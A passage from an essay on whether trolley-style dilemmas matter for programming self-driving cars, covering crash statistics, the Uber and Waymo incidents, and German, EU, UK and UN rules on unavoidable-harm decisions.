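Suppose something like the crossing example occurs once in every billion kilometres. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, puts Waymo's driving at more than 220 million miles, or about 350 million km. The fleet would then have a 30% chance of having met at least one such case. After 5 billion km, the chance would be over 99%. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, rejects the argument from rarity for this reason, although he is one of the main critics of trolley cases.

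The objection is more convincing as a point about priorities. American roads carry roughly 5 trillion km of traffic a year, so at the same invented rate a fully automated US fleet would face about 5,000 cases a year. If all of them were like the crossing, hitting the barrier instead of braking would prevent about 1,050 deaths. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, estimates that self-driving cars could prevent at least 12,000 US deaths a year just by ending crashes that involve alcohol, drugs, distraction or fatigue. If dilemmas were a hundred times rarer, choosing the barrier would save only about ten people a year. How much attention this choice deserves therefore depends on how often such dilemmas occur, which nobody has measured.

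### Cars designed never to reach a dilemma

David Twohig, who used to head a department for future vehicles at Waymo, says in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) that journalists and philosophers discuss the trolley problem but engineers don't. He thinks a driverless car must never get into such a situation, because its designers have built it never to react too late.

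That is a sensible design goal, but it doesn't guarantee the result, partly because the car shares the road with people who make mistakes. According to *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, other road users will go on causing collisions that an automated car can't avoid. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) describes a bus that swerves into an automated car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can brake and collide with the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. The bus could have hit even a stationary car, however carefully engineers had programmed it.

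Himmelreich has a subtler version of Twohig's objection. A trolley case requires a collision that the car can't avoid but in which it can still control who gets hurt, and he suspects that these conditions rarely occur together. A car whose systems have failed has no control. A working car at low speed has time to choose, but hitting a wall would probably only injure its passenger, while hitting a pedestrian might kill the pedestrian. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, the car may no longer be able to steer usefully. Himmelreich presents this as a worry, not a proof, because it depends on engineering facts.

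Rough figures for Keeling's bridge case suggest that a car can have partial control. Suppose the bus and the car are 42 metres apart and travelling towards each other at 14 metres per second each, so they would meet in 1.5 seconds. If the car needs half a second to respond, it has about a second left to halve its speed or move roughly 2.5 metres sideways, which could easily change who is hurt. Himmelreich's low-speed case still involves unavoidable harm in the wider sense, since the car must either endanger a pedestrian's life or injure its passenger. Most people would find this choice easier than the original puzzle, but the car still needs a rule for it.

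According to Nyholm, the philosopher Rebecca Davnall argued in 2019 that a car in good working order should always brake hard when it can't stop in time, because swerving is never safer. If she is right, engineers don't need to compare victims. But her claim is about vehicle dynamics, and a bus coming straight at the car is a difficult case for it.

### Keeling's reply that the cases needn't happen

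Keeling is willing to suppose that cars will never meet a trolley case. He sets out the objection like this:

1. Trolley cases are relevant to what a car should do when it can't avoid harming someone and must choose how to distribute the harm.
2. Cars will never face such choices.

Keeling argues that even if cars never meet trolley cases, it doesn't follow that these cases are irrelevant to programming them. That conclusion requires the premise that a case is relevant only if cars will actually meet it, which he thinks is false. The ideal gas law, for example, describes particles that take up no space and collide without losing energy. No real gas is like that, but physicists still use the law because real gases often behave in nearly the same way. Trolley cases similarly leave out complicating details so that we can find out which features make an act right or wrong.

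For example, suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist kills the pedestrians, or accelerate into him, which kills him and saves them. Keeling thinks braking is permissible. If so, avoiding harm can't be the only thing that matters, and this would be worth knowing even if such a case never occurred.

Keeling uses such cases against an early version of *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues wrote that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. They also consider driverless dilemmas too contrived to inform engineering or policy. Keeling reads them as claiming that harm is all that matters morally, but a main goal needn't be the only one. His example does count against programming a car only to minimise harm.

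The comparison with gases is helpful but incomplete. Physicists have measured how far real gases depart from the law and know that it becomes less accurate at high pressure and low temperature, but nobody has a similar measure for moral judgments. We may be confident in our judgment about the motorcyclist and still not know how confident to remain when the car estimates only a 60% chance that he will reach the crowd.

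### Uncertainty, fault and many parties

Nyholm and Jilles Smids made uncertainty one of their main objections in 2016. Emergency systems sometimes detect objects that don't exist and miss ones that do (Stanford CIS, 2015). Even if engineers settled on an ethical rule in advance, the car might be unable to determine how many people were in the next vehicle or how badly a crash would hurt them. Nyholm and Smids concluded that reasoning about risk is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes.

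Keeling replies with the standard model of choice under risk. The car has a set of possible situations, such as one where a pedestrian steps out and one where she doesn't, and assigns a probability to each. Every action leads to some outcome in each situation, and every outcome has a moral value. The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value:

expected value = sum over all situations of (probability of the situation × value of the outcome)

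Keeling argues that trolley cases help with the values, which the car needs whether or not it is certain of anything.

The version of the crossing where a lorry blocks the right-hand side shows how a judgment about a case with certain outcomes could change a decision made under uncertainty. Suppose an engineer concludes from trolley cases that a death caused by redirecting danger is worse than a death among people already in the car's path, and she multiplies the cyclist's risk by a weight k. Swerving then scores 0.50k + 0.02, against 0.61 for braking. If k is above 1.18, the car brakes instead of swerving towards the cyclist.

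This reply works well for considerations that engineers can express as weights on outcomes, but less well for fairness in distributing risk. If a car draws lots between two people, one of them is hit, just as if the engineers had picked that person beforehand, but many people think the lottery is fairer. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to include how the car made its choice, so he could give the lottery extra value. But he can't work out how much from a trolley case, because nobody in one has any chance of escaping their fate.

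Nyholm and Smids also objected that trolley cases leave out responsibility. When students ask whether they would go to prison for pushing the man off the footbridge, their teachers usually tell them to set the law aside, which nobody can do after a real crash. In 2016, for instance, Google admitted partial responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus.

Keeling answers that the difference between killing and letting die still matters even if fault matters too, and that no set of imagined cases could provide the whole answer. This is mostly right, but he goes too far in saying that a feature either matters morally or it doesn't. Whether a feature matters can depend on the other facts of the case. Redirecting danger towards a pedestrian might be much easier to justify if the pedestrian had recklessly created it. An engineer who uses cases where everyone is innocent to decide how much weight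 to give against redirecting danger might apply that weight in cases where it should be smaller or zero.

The last of these objections is that one bystander decides what to do with the trolley, while manufacturers, passengers, pedestrians and governments all have an interest in a car's software. Himmelreich infers that people who disagree about morality need a political compromise, not a moral answer. Keeling accepts that a rule needs broad public acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough. Most people accept laws against theft and murder partly because those acts are wrong, and if a society agreed on an immoral rule for its cars, there would still be a moral reason to reject it. That seems right, and it leaves room for people to use trolley cases as arguments when working out the compromise.

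### Decisions in ordinary traffic

Some critics think the debate draws attention away from choices that affect many more people. Himmelreich's example is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing that it can't see clearly. A human driver slows down by feel, but software needs exact instructions. Suppose slowing down delays passengers by three seconds and reduces the chance of a death by one in 50 million at each crossing. Over 100 million crossings, it would save two lives and take up about nine and a half years of people's time. Few people would object to that, but many would object if slowing down further added another ten seconds per crossing and saved only a tenth of a life in total.

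Copying human drivers wouldn't avoid the problem, because studies have found that drivers discriminate by age, race and income when they yield to pedestrians. Himmelreich also describes how liability law could make the problem worse. US courts base damages partly on lost income, so a manufacturer that wanted to limit its costs would have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods.

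Roff objects that the trolley picture is wrong about how a car decides. She expects cars to use a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions made with incomplete information. The car has a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for the states the world might be in, and updates it after each action. During training, the software learns a policy, which links beliefs to actions, by trying to collect as much reward as possible:

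total reward = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Engineers have to choose γ, and the choice can affect safety in a way that trolley cases don't help them notice. If the car takes ten steps a second and γ is 0.99, a penalty for a collision five seconds away counts for about 61% of its full value. If γ is 0.95, it counts for only 8%, so the penalty does much less to make the car slow down early.

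Roff also says that a learning car would need hundreds or thousands of practice dilemmas, and that the mathematics can't help unless somebody already knows the right answer. She concludes that trolley problems have no place in choosing a car's objectives. But the reward function needs penalties for hitting a cyclist and for hitting a pedestrian, and their relative size determines where the car goes at the blocked crossing. Her argument that engineers should justify their objectives applies to those penalties too.

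Keeling partly agrees with Roff about learning systems. He concedes that they can't follow the explicit collision algorithms that some philosophers, including Leben, have written, and that these algorithms assume more knowledge than a car has. He therefore separates a decision procedure, a method for choosing, from a criterion of rightness, which explains why a choice is right. Trolley cases can provide the criterion, and engineers can then use it to judge a learned system's behaviour without programming the criterion as a list of rules. Keeling may concede more than he needs to, since the Munich planner applies an explicit objective to uncertain predictions, at least in simulation.

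Keeling mentions Frances Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm as a possible criterion. It allows an act that kills one person if the event that kills him also saves a larger number, but not if his death is only a means of saving them. At the blocked crossing, turning the wheel both saves the pedestrians and endangers the cyclist, so the principle doesn't rule it out. The principle would be more useful for a controller that might put an occupied car in the way of a runaway.

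In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, De Freitas and colleagues reject the dilemmas as a basis for policy. Their later paper, *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (2021), recommends testing how cars behave in traffic. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless dilemmas* says the tests should check whether driving is safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. These criteria would be more useful to a regulator than an answer to the footbridge dilemma. But they can conflict, as comfort and safety did in the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian.

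### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel who was supposed to take over if necessary. The local police chief said the collision would have been difficult to avoid, but her department later called it "entirely avoidable".

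The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious US transport accidents, found that the car was travelling at 43 mph when it first detected Herzberg, about six seconds and 115 metres before the impact. It could have stopped in about 27 metres. But the software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it ignored her earlier movements and predicted a different path.

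Uber's car didn't determine that it needed to brake hard until about 1.3 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait for a second while it checked the danger, so that false alarms wouldn't make it drive erratically. Uber relied on the employee at the wheel to act in the meantime, but the car didn't warn her. Tempe police concluded that she had been streaming a television programme.

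The one-second delay alone greatly increased the impact speed. At 43 mph, a car covers about 25 metres in 1.3 seconds. If the car had braked immediately at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit Herzberg at about 10 mph. After the delay, the same braking gives an impact at about 38 mph, close to the 39 mph investigators reported.

The car that killed Herzberg could have slowed down several seconds earlier without seriously endangering anyone, so her death wasn't an unavoidable-harm case. Uber's engineers had made a trade-off long before that evening about when the car should brake. Waiting to confirm what an uncertain shape is endangers whoever is in front, but braking for every one jolts the passengers and may cause the driver behind to run into the car.

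Suppose that over some distance the delay prevents 1,000 needless hard stops, each with a one in 100,000 chance of killing somebody. That prevents 0.01 expected deaths. If the delay also raises one real pedestrian's risk of death by 50 percentage points, it adds 0.5 expected deaths, fifty times as many as it prevents. Engineers who checked only how often the car braked needlessly would think the delay had improved the car.

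Nyholm describes how the novelist Dorothy Allison, asked whom to save when there is only one lifeboat, refused to choose and questioned why nobody had provided more lifeboats. Similarly, the useful questions about Herzberg's death are why the car took more than four seconds to recognise the danger and why Uber allowed a further one-second delay.

### The crash data

Slotkin reports that, by Waymo's own figures, its cars have been in 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers on the same roads. Pedestrian injuries were down by 93%, crashes with cyclists by 84% and crashes at intersections by 96%. Slotkin adds that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions, but Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, who wrote one of them, worked for Waymo. Their 2025 article in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles. Independent researchers should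 repeat the comparison, though the differences are so large that a modest bias couldn't explain them.

The figures support the critics' claim that avoiding crashes matters far more than choosing between victims, but they don't show that dilemmas are a negligible share of the crashes that remain. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes, two of which involve a real choice of victim, and automation prevents 94, including one of those two. The number of dilemmas would halve, but their share of serious crashes would rise from one in 50 to one in six.

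No published study appears to have counted crashes in which an automated car had to choose whom to endanger. US regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, but the reports don't describe what else the car could have done. To count dilemmas, researchers would need the car's recordings. They could replay the last few seconds of each serious crash and check whether any available manoeuvre would have spared everyone and, if not, whether different manoeuvres would have endangered different people. They should include near misses too, since a car that endangered a cyclist made the same choice whether or not it hit him.

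Even a record with no such cases would prove little so far. With none in 350 million km, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about one case per 120 million km, which would mean over 40,000 a year on American roads.

### A child outside a school

In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and suffered minor injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, began investigating whether the car had driven cautiously enough given the school and the time of day.

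Waymo said its car braked hard and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit a child. It also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car handled the emergency better than a person would have. There is no sign that it had to choose between the child and anyone else, since braking was clearly the right response.

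The more important choice was how fast to drive past the school. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so if the car had been going slightly under 16 mph instead of 17 and had braked just as hard from the same point, it would have stopped in time (17² − 6² is about 15.9²). Waymo's comparison starts both drivers at the same speed, but a careful human might have been driving more slowly before the child appeared.

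Driving more slowly past every school would have drawbacks, and so would stopping whenever the software is unsure. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Slotkin describes how some Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections to wait for confirmation from a remote team, which received requests faster than it could answer them. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections without a crash, but the stopped ones got in other drivers' way. The delay could have harmed someone if one of those drivers had been taking a patient to hospital.

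### Studying everyday judgments

Researchers at North Carolina State University want to find out what people think about ordinary driving decisions. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Dario Cecchini, Veljko Dubljević and Sean Brantley have designed seven traffic scenarios in virtual reality. In one of them, a parent has to decide whether to run a red light to get a child to school on time.

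The experiment is based on the Agent Deed Consequence model, which holds that people judge an act by the person's character or intention, the deed itself and its consequences. Each of the three can be good or bad, so every scenario has eight versions. In one, a caring parent brakes at a yellow light and arrives on time. In another, an abusive parent runs a red light and causes an accident. Participants see one version of each scenario and rate the driver's behaviour from one to ten. The researchers can estimate how much the deed matters, separately from character and outcome, by comparing the average rating of the four versions in which the parent runs the light with that of the other four.

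When the group announced the project in 2023, it had finished pilot tests and was planning to collect data from thousands of people. After that, it planned to run more interactive experiments, then develop algorithms for cars and test them. A later paper, *Goodness behind a wheel*, uses the same three factors to study moral judgment in traffic simulations.

This approach has an advantage over the Moral Machine, because drivers make such decisions every day and participants can draw on experience. But a car isn't caring or abusive, so the ratings of character have no obvious use in its software. Participants also know how each scenario ended, whereas a controller has to act before the outcome is known. If people judge running a red light more leniently when nobody was hurt, engineers shouldn't program that leniency into a car, since the next car to run the light could hit someone.

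## Who may set the rule

If nobody else sets a rule for unavoidable-harm cases, the manufacturer sets one by default, because its car will do something at the crossing whether or not anyone has discussed it. There are reasons to leave the decision with the manufacturer, which knows best what its sensors and brakes can do, can correct a bad rule with a software update, and may have to pay the victims. But its income comes from the people inside the car, and the pedestrians and the cyclist never agreed to anything. *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a Technical University of Munich interview with Christoph Lütge, is headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies." Lütge is a business ethicist who sat on a commission that advised the German government.

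Owners could set the rule, but each has a reason to favour the occupant, and if they all do, they can all end up less safe. Surveys would include everyone who uses the roads, not only people who buy cars. However, their results vary with the wording of the question, and a driving majority could approve a rule that endangers cyclists. Experts have time to think through consequences that a survey respondent would miss, but nobody elected them, and they disagree about the morality too.

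Legislators can bind every manufacturer at once, they answer to cyclists as well as drivers, and voters can remove them. Kirchmair, a legal scholar, argues that legislators must make the decision because neither companies nor private individuals may decide over life and death outside emergencies. The main objection is that legislators gain little by announcing who should be hit, so they may say nothing or write a rule too vague to program. Germany was the first country to put such cases into a statute, but it left open the hardest question, which is how a vehicle should choose between human lives.

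### Germany's ethics commission

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of fourteen people, including philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. Its report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), named after the ministry that published it, contains 20 rules, and three of them deal directly with unavoidable harm:

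- Rule 7 puts human life above damage to animals or property.
- Rule 8 holds that a genuine dilemma, such as one life against another, depends on the actual situation, so nobody can standardise it or program an answer that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features and prohibits offsetting victims against one another. It adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and that people involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who aren't.

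The parts of Rule 9 are hard to reconcile, and the commission's members didn't agree on a single explanation. In one passage they accept that programming cars to minimise victims could be justified if it lowered every road user's risk equally, because it would then also have been in the eventual victims' interest before anyone knew who they would be. In the next they refuse to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and call each individual "sacrosanct". They then suggest a possible exception for cases where several people are already in immediate danger, as in Kohler's puzzle.

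At the crossing, the ban on sacrificing uninvolved people seems to favour the barrier, because the occupant's trip created the danger. But the commission also says nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others, which seems to count against the barrier. The rules don't settle whether a 40% risk of death amounts to a sacrifice.

### The judgment on hijacked aircraft

The commission's caution stems from a judgment of 15 February 2006, in which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law passed the year before. The law had allowed the German air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon against people and nothing else could stop them. The court held that the constitution didn't let the federal government use the military in this way. It also held that shooting down an aircraft with innocent people on board would violate their right to life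 and their human dignity, which the first article of the constitution calls inviolable. The court reasoned that the state would be treating these people as mere objects in an operation to save others.

The court rejected several defences of the law. It didn't matter that the passengers would probably have died minutes later, because the constitution protects a life regardless of how long it will last. The court also dismissed the idea that passengers consent to being shot down when they board a plane, calling it an unrealistic fiction. The state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but only by means that respect the dignity of the people in the air. The court saw no such problem with shooting down an aircraft that carried only the attackers. It left open how criminal law would judge a pilot who fired anyway, which is close to the question Welzel asked about his railway official.

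Under the doctrine of double effect, the passengers' deaths would not have been a means to anything, because the air force could have stopped the attack just as well if only the hijackers had been aboard. The court's idea of treating people as objects is therefore wider than the doctrine's idea of using them, so a manufacturer can't avoid the judgment just by showing that its car would have swerved even if no cyclist had been there.

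But the judgment was about the state deliberately killing identifiable people who were almost certain to die. At the crossing, the cyclist has an even chance of surviving, and nobody knew who he would be when the engineers wrote the rule. Lawyers disagree about how much these differences matter.

### What section 1e requires and leaves open

The German parliament passed its Act on Autonomous Driving in 2021. The Act added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, which the justice ministry publishes, with amendments up to May 2026, as the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). A car that drives itself without a driver in an approved area must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

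- It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it can't avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
- If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it applies no further weighting based on personal characteristics.

The German text of the third condition refers to endangering lives, although a common English translation uses "harm". The German wording suits a controller better because it covers a choice between a 30% and a 50% risk of death as well as a choice between certain deaths.

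Section 1e doesn't mention numbers of people, so it neither adopts the commission's ban on offsetting victims nor requires a car to protect the larger group. *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS, also notes that the law doesn't explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments. A 2022 decree added that a car must not prioritize protecting its occupants over protecting other road users and uninvolved people. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule", after the Mercedes manager's remark about saving the person in the car.

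The table applies the statute and the decree to four objectives. The third counts the occupant's risk twice.

| Objective | At the crossing | If a lorry blocks the right-hand side | German rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected deaths | Hits the barrier | Swerves at the cyclist | No express ban |
| Worst-off rule | Brakes | Brakes | No express ban |
| Double weight on the occupant | Swerves at the cyclist | Swerves at the cyclist | The decree appears to forbid it |
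| Fewest years of life lost | Depends on people's ages | Depends on people's ages | Section 1e forbids it |

Two manufacturers could therefore comply with the decree and sell cars that make opposite choices. The decree protects the cyclist when the choice is between the cyclist and the occupant, but it doesn't cover a choice between the cyclist and the pedestrians. It also doesn't stop a manufacturer from giving the occupant less weight than everyone else, as Kauppinen would.

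Most German legal scholars think that human dignity rules out offsetting lives, and a court could read the statute that way even though it contains no express ban. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, conclude that the Act doesn't handle unavoidable accidents well. They regard it as a cautious first step that was written mainly for public and corporate fleets and that parliament will have to amend.

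The second condition also lacks a threshold below which a car may ignore a risk to life, and any rule that puts life first needs one.

The manufacturer declares that its car meets these conditions, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority then grants the operating permit. A person supervises each car remotely and can propose a manoeuvre when it gets stuck. The car must not carry out any proposal that would endanger someone, so the supervisor can't choose a victim.

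The Act also makes the car's keeper store data after accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves, and lets the authority share non-personal data with universities for accident research. This could help researchers count real dilemmas. But the required data include details such as position, speed, acceleration and software version, not where other people were or which manoeuvres the controller rejected. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the car had a choice of victim.

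### Does the duty to protect life favour the larger group?

Kirchmair thinks Germany's silence on numbers is a mistake that other countries shouldn't copy. He bases his case on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life in 46 countries. Roughly, he argues:

1. Article 2 obliges states to take reasonable precautions against deadly dangers they know about, and road traffic is one of them.
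2. A state that sets no rule for dilemmas still affects who dies, because it leaves the choice to manufacturers.
3. A rule made in advance doesn't single anyone out for death. It compares probabilities of harm among people who all use the roads and face similar risks.
4. If those people didn't know whether they would be in the larger or the smaller group, they would want cars to protect the larger one.
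5. The duty to protect life therefore supports a rule that protects the larger group, perhaps even when the smaller group is almost certain to die.

Kirchmair thinks Article 2 neither forbids nor requires such a rule, and that only a decision by the European Court of Human Rights would settle the question. The closest precedent he finds is *Finogenov v. Russia*, about the gas that Russian forces used to end the siege of a Moscow theatre in 2002. The gas killed many hostages, but the court accepted the decision to use it, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. However, swerving a car at the cyclist does nothing to help him, whereas the gas was also meant to rescue the people it endangered, as Kirchmair concedes.

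Someone who starts from dignity can accept the first two steps and still reject the conclusion. A state owes the cyclist as much protection as the pedestrians, so its duty to protect doesn't by itself show that it may endanger him for their sake. If the law orders cars to turn towards the smaller group, the state decides in advance that some people will bear danger for the benefit of others. On this view, the number of people saved can't justify that decision, because each person's dignity has the same protection however many people are on the other side. The Austrian lawyer Iris Eisenberger has argued on similar grounds against programming cars to kill as few people as possible. Saying that the cyclist would have agreed beforehand doesn't help much either, since the court refused to infer consent from boarding an aircraft.

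The appeal to shared risk in the third and fourth steps also fails for people who, like Taurek's southerners, know they are at greater risk than others. The German commission allowed for this when it spoke of lowering everyone's risk equally.

Kirchmair's supporters could reply that German law already settles matters of life and death in advance, for example by ranking patients who need a donor organ. But those rules only distribute help, as do the medical precedents for counting age. Police powers to shoot a hostage-taker are no better a comparison, because the hostage-taker created the danger.

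The dignity view is harder to defend when everyone is already in the car's path. If a car will hit either three people or one of the same three, refusing to count lives doesn't spare anyone from being treated as an object, and it could leave two more people dead. The German commission was willing to consider minimising harm in such a case. The remaining dispute is mostly about people like the cyclist, whom the car would endanger only by leaving its lane. Kirchmair's argument is a good reason for parliament to decide such cases openly, but not yet enough reason to decide against the cyclist.

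### Britain, the European Union and the United Nations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles but sets no rule for dilemmas. Officials will use the principles when they decide whether a car is safe enough to drive itself. The principles must aim to make automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer with the cars than without them. In June 2025 the government began collecting evidence on what the principles should be, and it planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

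Both aims concern overall safety. A fleet that halved road deaths could meet them and still swerve toward every cyclist beside a blocked crossing. The principles could also cover how cars distribute the remaining danger, but the Act doesn't require this.

An expert group appointed by the European Commission published 20 recommendations in September 2020. The group doubted that anyone could regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash, or that a car could easily switch from ordinary risk management to a special mode for dilemmas. It proposed that a car's behaviour in a crash should follow from how it distributes risk all the time, with the aim of making roads safer and reducing inequality between kinds of road user. The Munich planner works in a similar way, and in both cases somebody still has to choose the weights. The group wanted the public involved in that choice.

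One recommendation was to examine when automated cars might break traffic rules for safety. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) examines what this would require for two kinds of violation, speeding and mounting the pavement.

The recommendations are not binding, but a 2022 EU regulation on approving fully automated vehicles is. Like German law, it bans weighting people by personal characteristics and giving people outside the car lower priority than those inside. Under the regulation, a car should also take the vulnerability of road users into account. If vulnerability includes frailty as well as not being protected by a vehicle body, engineers may use age to predict injuries but not to rank lives. On the number of people at risk, the regulation requires only that the car minimise risks to occupants and other road users. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reported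 in February that the European Commission planned changes to allow approval of automated cars in unlimited series, and described the whole framework as still in flux.

The most specific provision in force comes from the United Nations body for vehicle rules, whose Regulation 157 sets three conditions for swerving. The regulation covers systems where a person must be ready to take over. Hölzer points out that this makes little difference in an emergency, because asking someone to take over moments before a collision is pointless. He also reads the German Act as requiring something similar, since a car can't aim to reduce harm by swerving unless it can foresee the result. That reading is plausible, but it only excludes swerves whose effects are unclear. It leaves open what the car should do when it can predict that swerving will endanger one person instead of two.

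A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems passed a working party in January 2026 and was due for a final vote in June. It would require manufacturers to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. Countries normally have about six months to object to a new UN regulation, so even if the vote passed on schedule, the regulation would not apply until around the start of 2027.

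### Adjusting theory and opinion to each other

None of these bodies takes its rule from a survey, but legislators still need a way to use public opinion without simply obeying it. The philosophers Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed one in 2021, which they call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. The name comes from Rawls, who thought people should revise their principles in light of their judgments about particular cases, and those judgments in light of their principles, until the two fit together.

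In the version for policy, researchers first collect the public's preferences and "launder" them, removing those that result from bias or a badly designed question. They would look for flaws like the Moral Machine's lack of an option to treat people equally. They then select moral theories, preferably ones that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism. A policy has more support the better it matches both the remaining preferences and the selected theories.

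Paulo and Kirchmair adopted this method in their 2025 book and added human rights as a tie-breaker. In Hölzer's account, they find that survey results on age conflict, depending on whether people could choose to ignore it. Ethical theories conflict too, because a utilitarian would favour the young and a Kantian would forbid any distinction. Paulo and Kirchmair break the tie with human rights law, which bans discrimination, including age discrimination in most places, and conclude that the car should ignore age.

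Hölzer objects that the method does not specify how to balance theories and judgments. In Rawls's version, each is used to correct the other, whereas here they seem to be added together with no stated weights. Suppose 80% of the public accept policy A but only one of three theories supports it, while 40% accept policy B and all three theories support it. If opinion and theory count equally, B wins by 0.70 to 0.57. If opinion gets more than 62.5% of the weight, A wins. Dropping one theory could also change the result.

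He also doubts that human rights add an independent reason, since the ban on discrimination partly restates what the Kantian already said. And a tie-breaker that excludes some policies may still allow several others. This is a serious problem for the question Germany left open. If Article 2 neither forbids nor requires cars to protect the larger group, as Kirchmair holds, it can't do much to break a tie over whether they should. Paulo and Kirchmair can answer that there is no tie, because public support for saving more people is so strong. But that answer lets public opinion decide the matter, and the cyclist may want a justification for that.

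The method is still useful because it requires policymakers to write down which preferences they discarded and which theories they consulted, so critics can challenge each choice.

### What 46 experts said

People who build and regulate these cars do not seem to have agreed on an answer. *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 46 of them, 24 in Switzerland and 22 elsewhere. Thirty-three had worked directly on developing automated vehicles, ten had related experience in fields such as traffic control, and three worked for regulators.

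Each expert considered two cases. In the first, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed the facts to challenge each expert's answer, for instance by adding people or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

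Thirteen experts kept their view in both cases, eight changed it in both, and eight changed it in one. Eleven wavered without committing, and six avoided the question, including one who suggested a coin toss.

The experts' reasons were as varied as the public's. Seventeen appealed to the number of lives, though some of them only for practical reasons, such as that a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's. Ten gave priority to the rules of the road. Ten mentioned responsibility, and eight experts refused to endanger the pedestrian beside the boulder, however many people were in the car, because the occupants had chosen the risk of travelling. Five wanted to know how good or valuable the people were, which German law wouldn't let a car consider. Three would protect the occupant whatever the alternative.

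These figures don't show how common each view is among experts, because follow-up questions varied between interviews, most of the experts worked in Western countries, and the researchers wanted to understand reasons, not measure support. But the interviews are evidence against leaving the rule to whoever writes the software. One expert took "a company PR perspective" on saving a school bus full of children, then found that killing one person also looked bad for the company.

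### Rules precise enough to program

Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair argued in 2025 that existing law leaves the rule to manufacturers. They worked through three traffic scenarios under German and EU law and found the law incomplete and very vague. It is written in abstract language for human readers, and it doesn't account for a car's imperfect perception or for its ability to predict only probabilities. Someone has to translate the law into numbers, and manufacturers will do it if regulators don't.

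An engineer could in good faith read the EU's instruction to minimise risks to occupants and other road users in three ways. If it means the total risk, the car at the crossing hits the barrier. If it means the highest risk to any one person, the car brakes. If it means the risk to each group separately, no manoeuvre satisfies it, because braking is safest for the occupant and hitting the barrier is safest for everyone else.

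A law that settled the matter would have to define harm and specify how to add it up, which risks are too small to consider, and whether danger that a car redirects counts for more than danger it leaves where it is. Paulo and Kirchmair want this precision, but they also want to leave manufacturers room to find the best technical solutions. Both are possible if parliament sets the moral weights and leaves the engineering to manufacturers. For example, it could specify how much a cyclist's risk counts, but it should let manufacturers decide how a car detects the cyclist.

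Figures in a statute could look more exact than anyone's moral views are, and parliament could be slow to correct them. Legislators could reduce the delay by letting a regulator revise the figures within limits. The appearance of exactness is harder to avoid, but leaving the figures out of the law would make them harder for outsiders to find without making the car's behaviour any less exact.

Suppose parliament decided that redirected danger counts one and a half times as much as other danger. With two pedestrians at the blocked crossing, the car would brake. With three, braking would score 0.91 and swerving 0.77, so the car would swerve at the cyclist. Voters who thought three was too few to justify swerving could ask their representatives for a higher weight.
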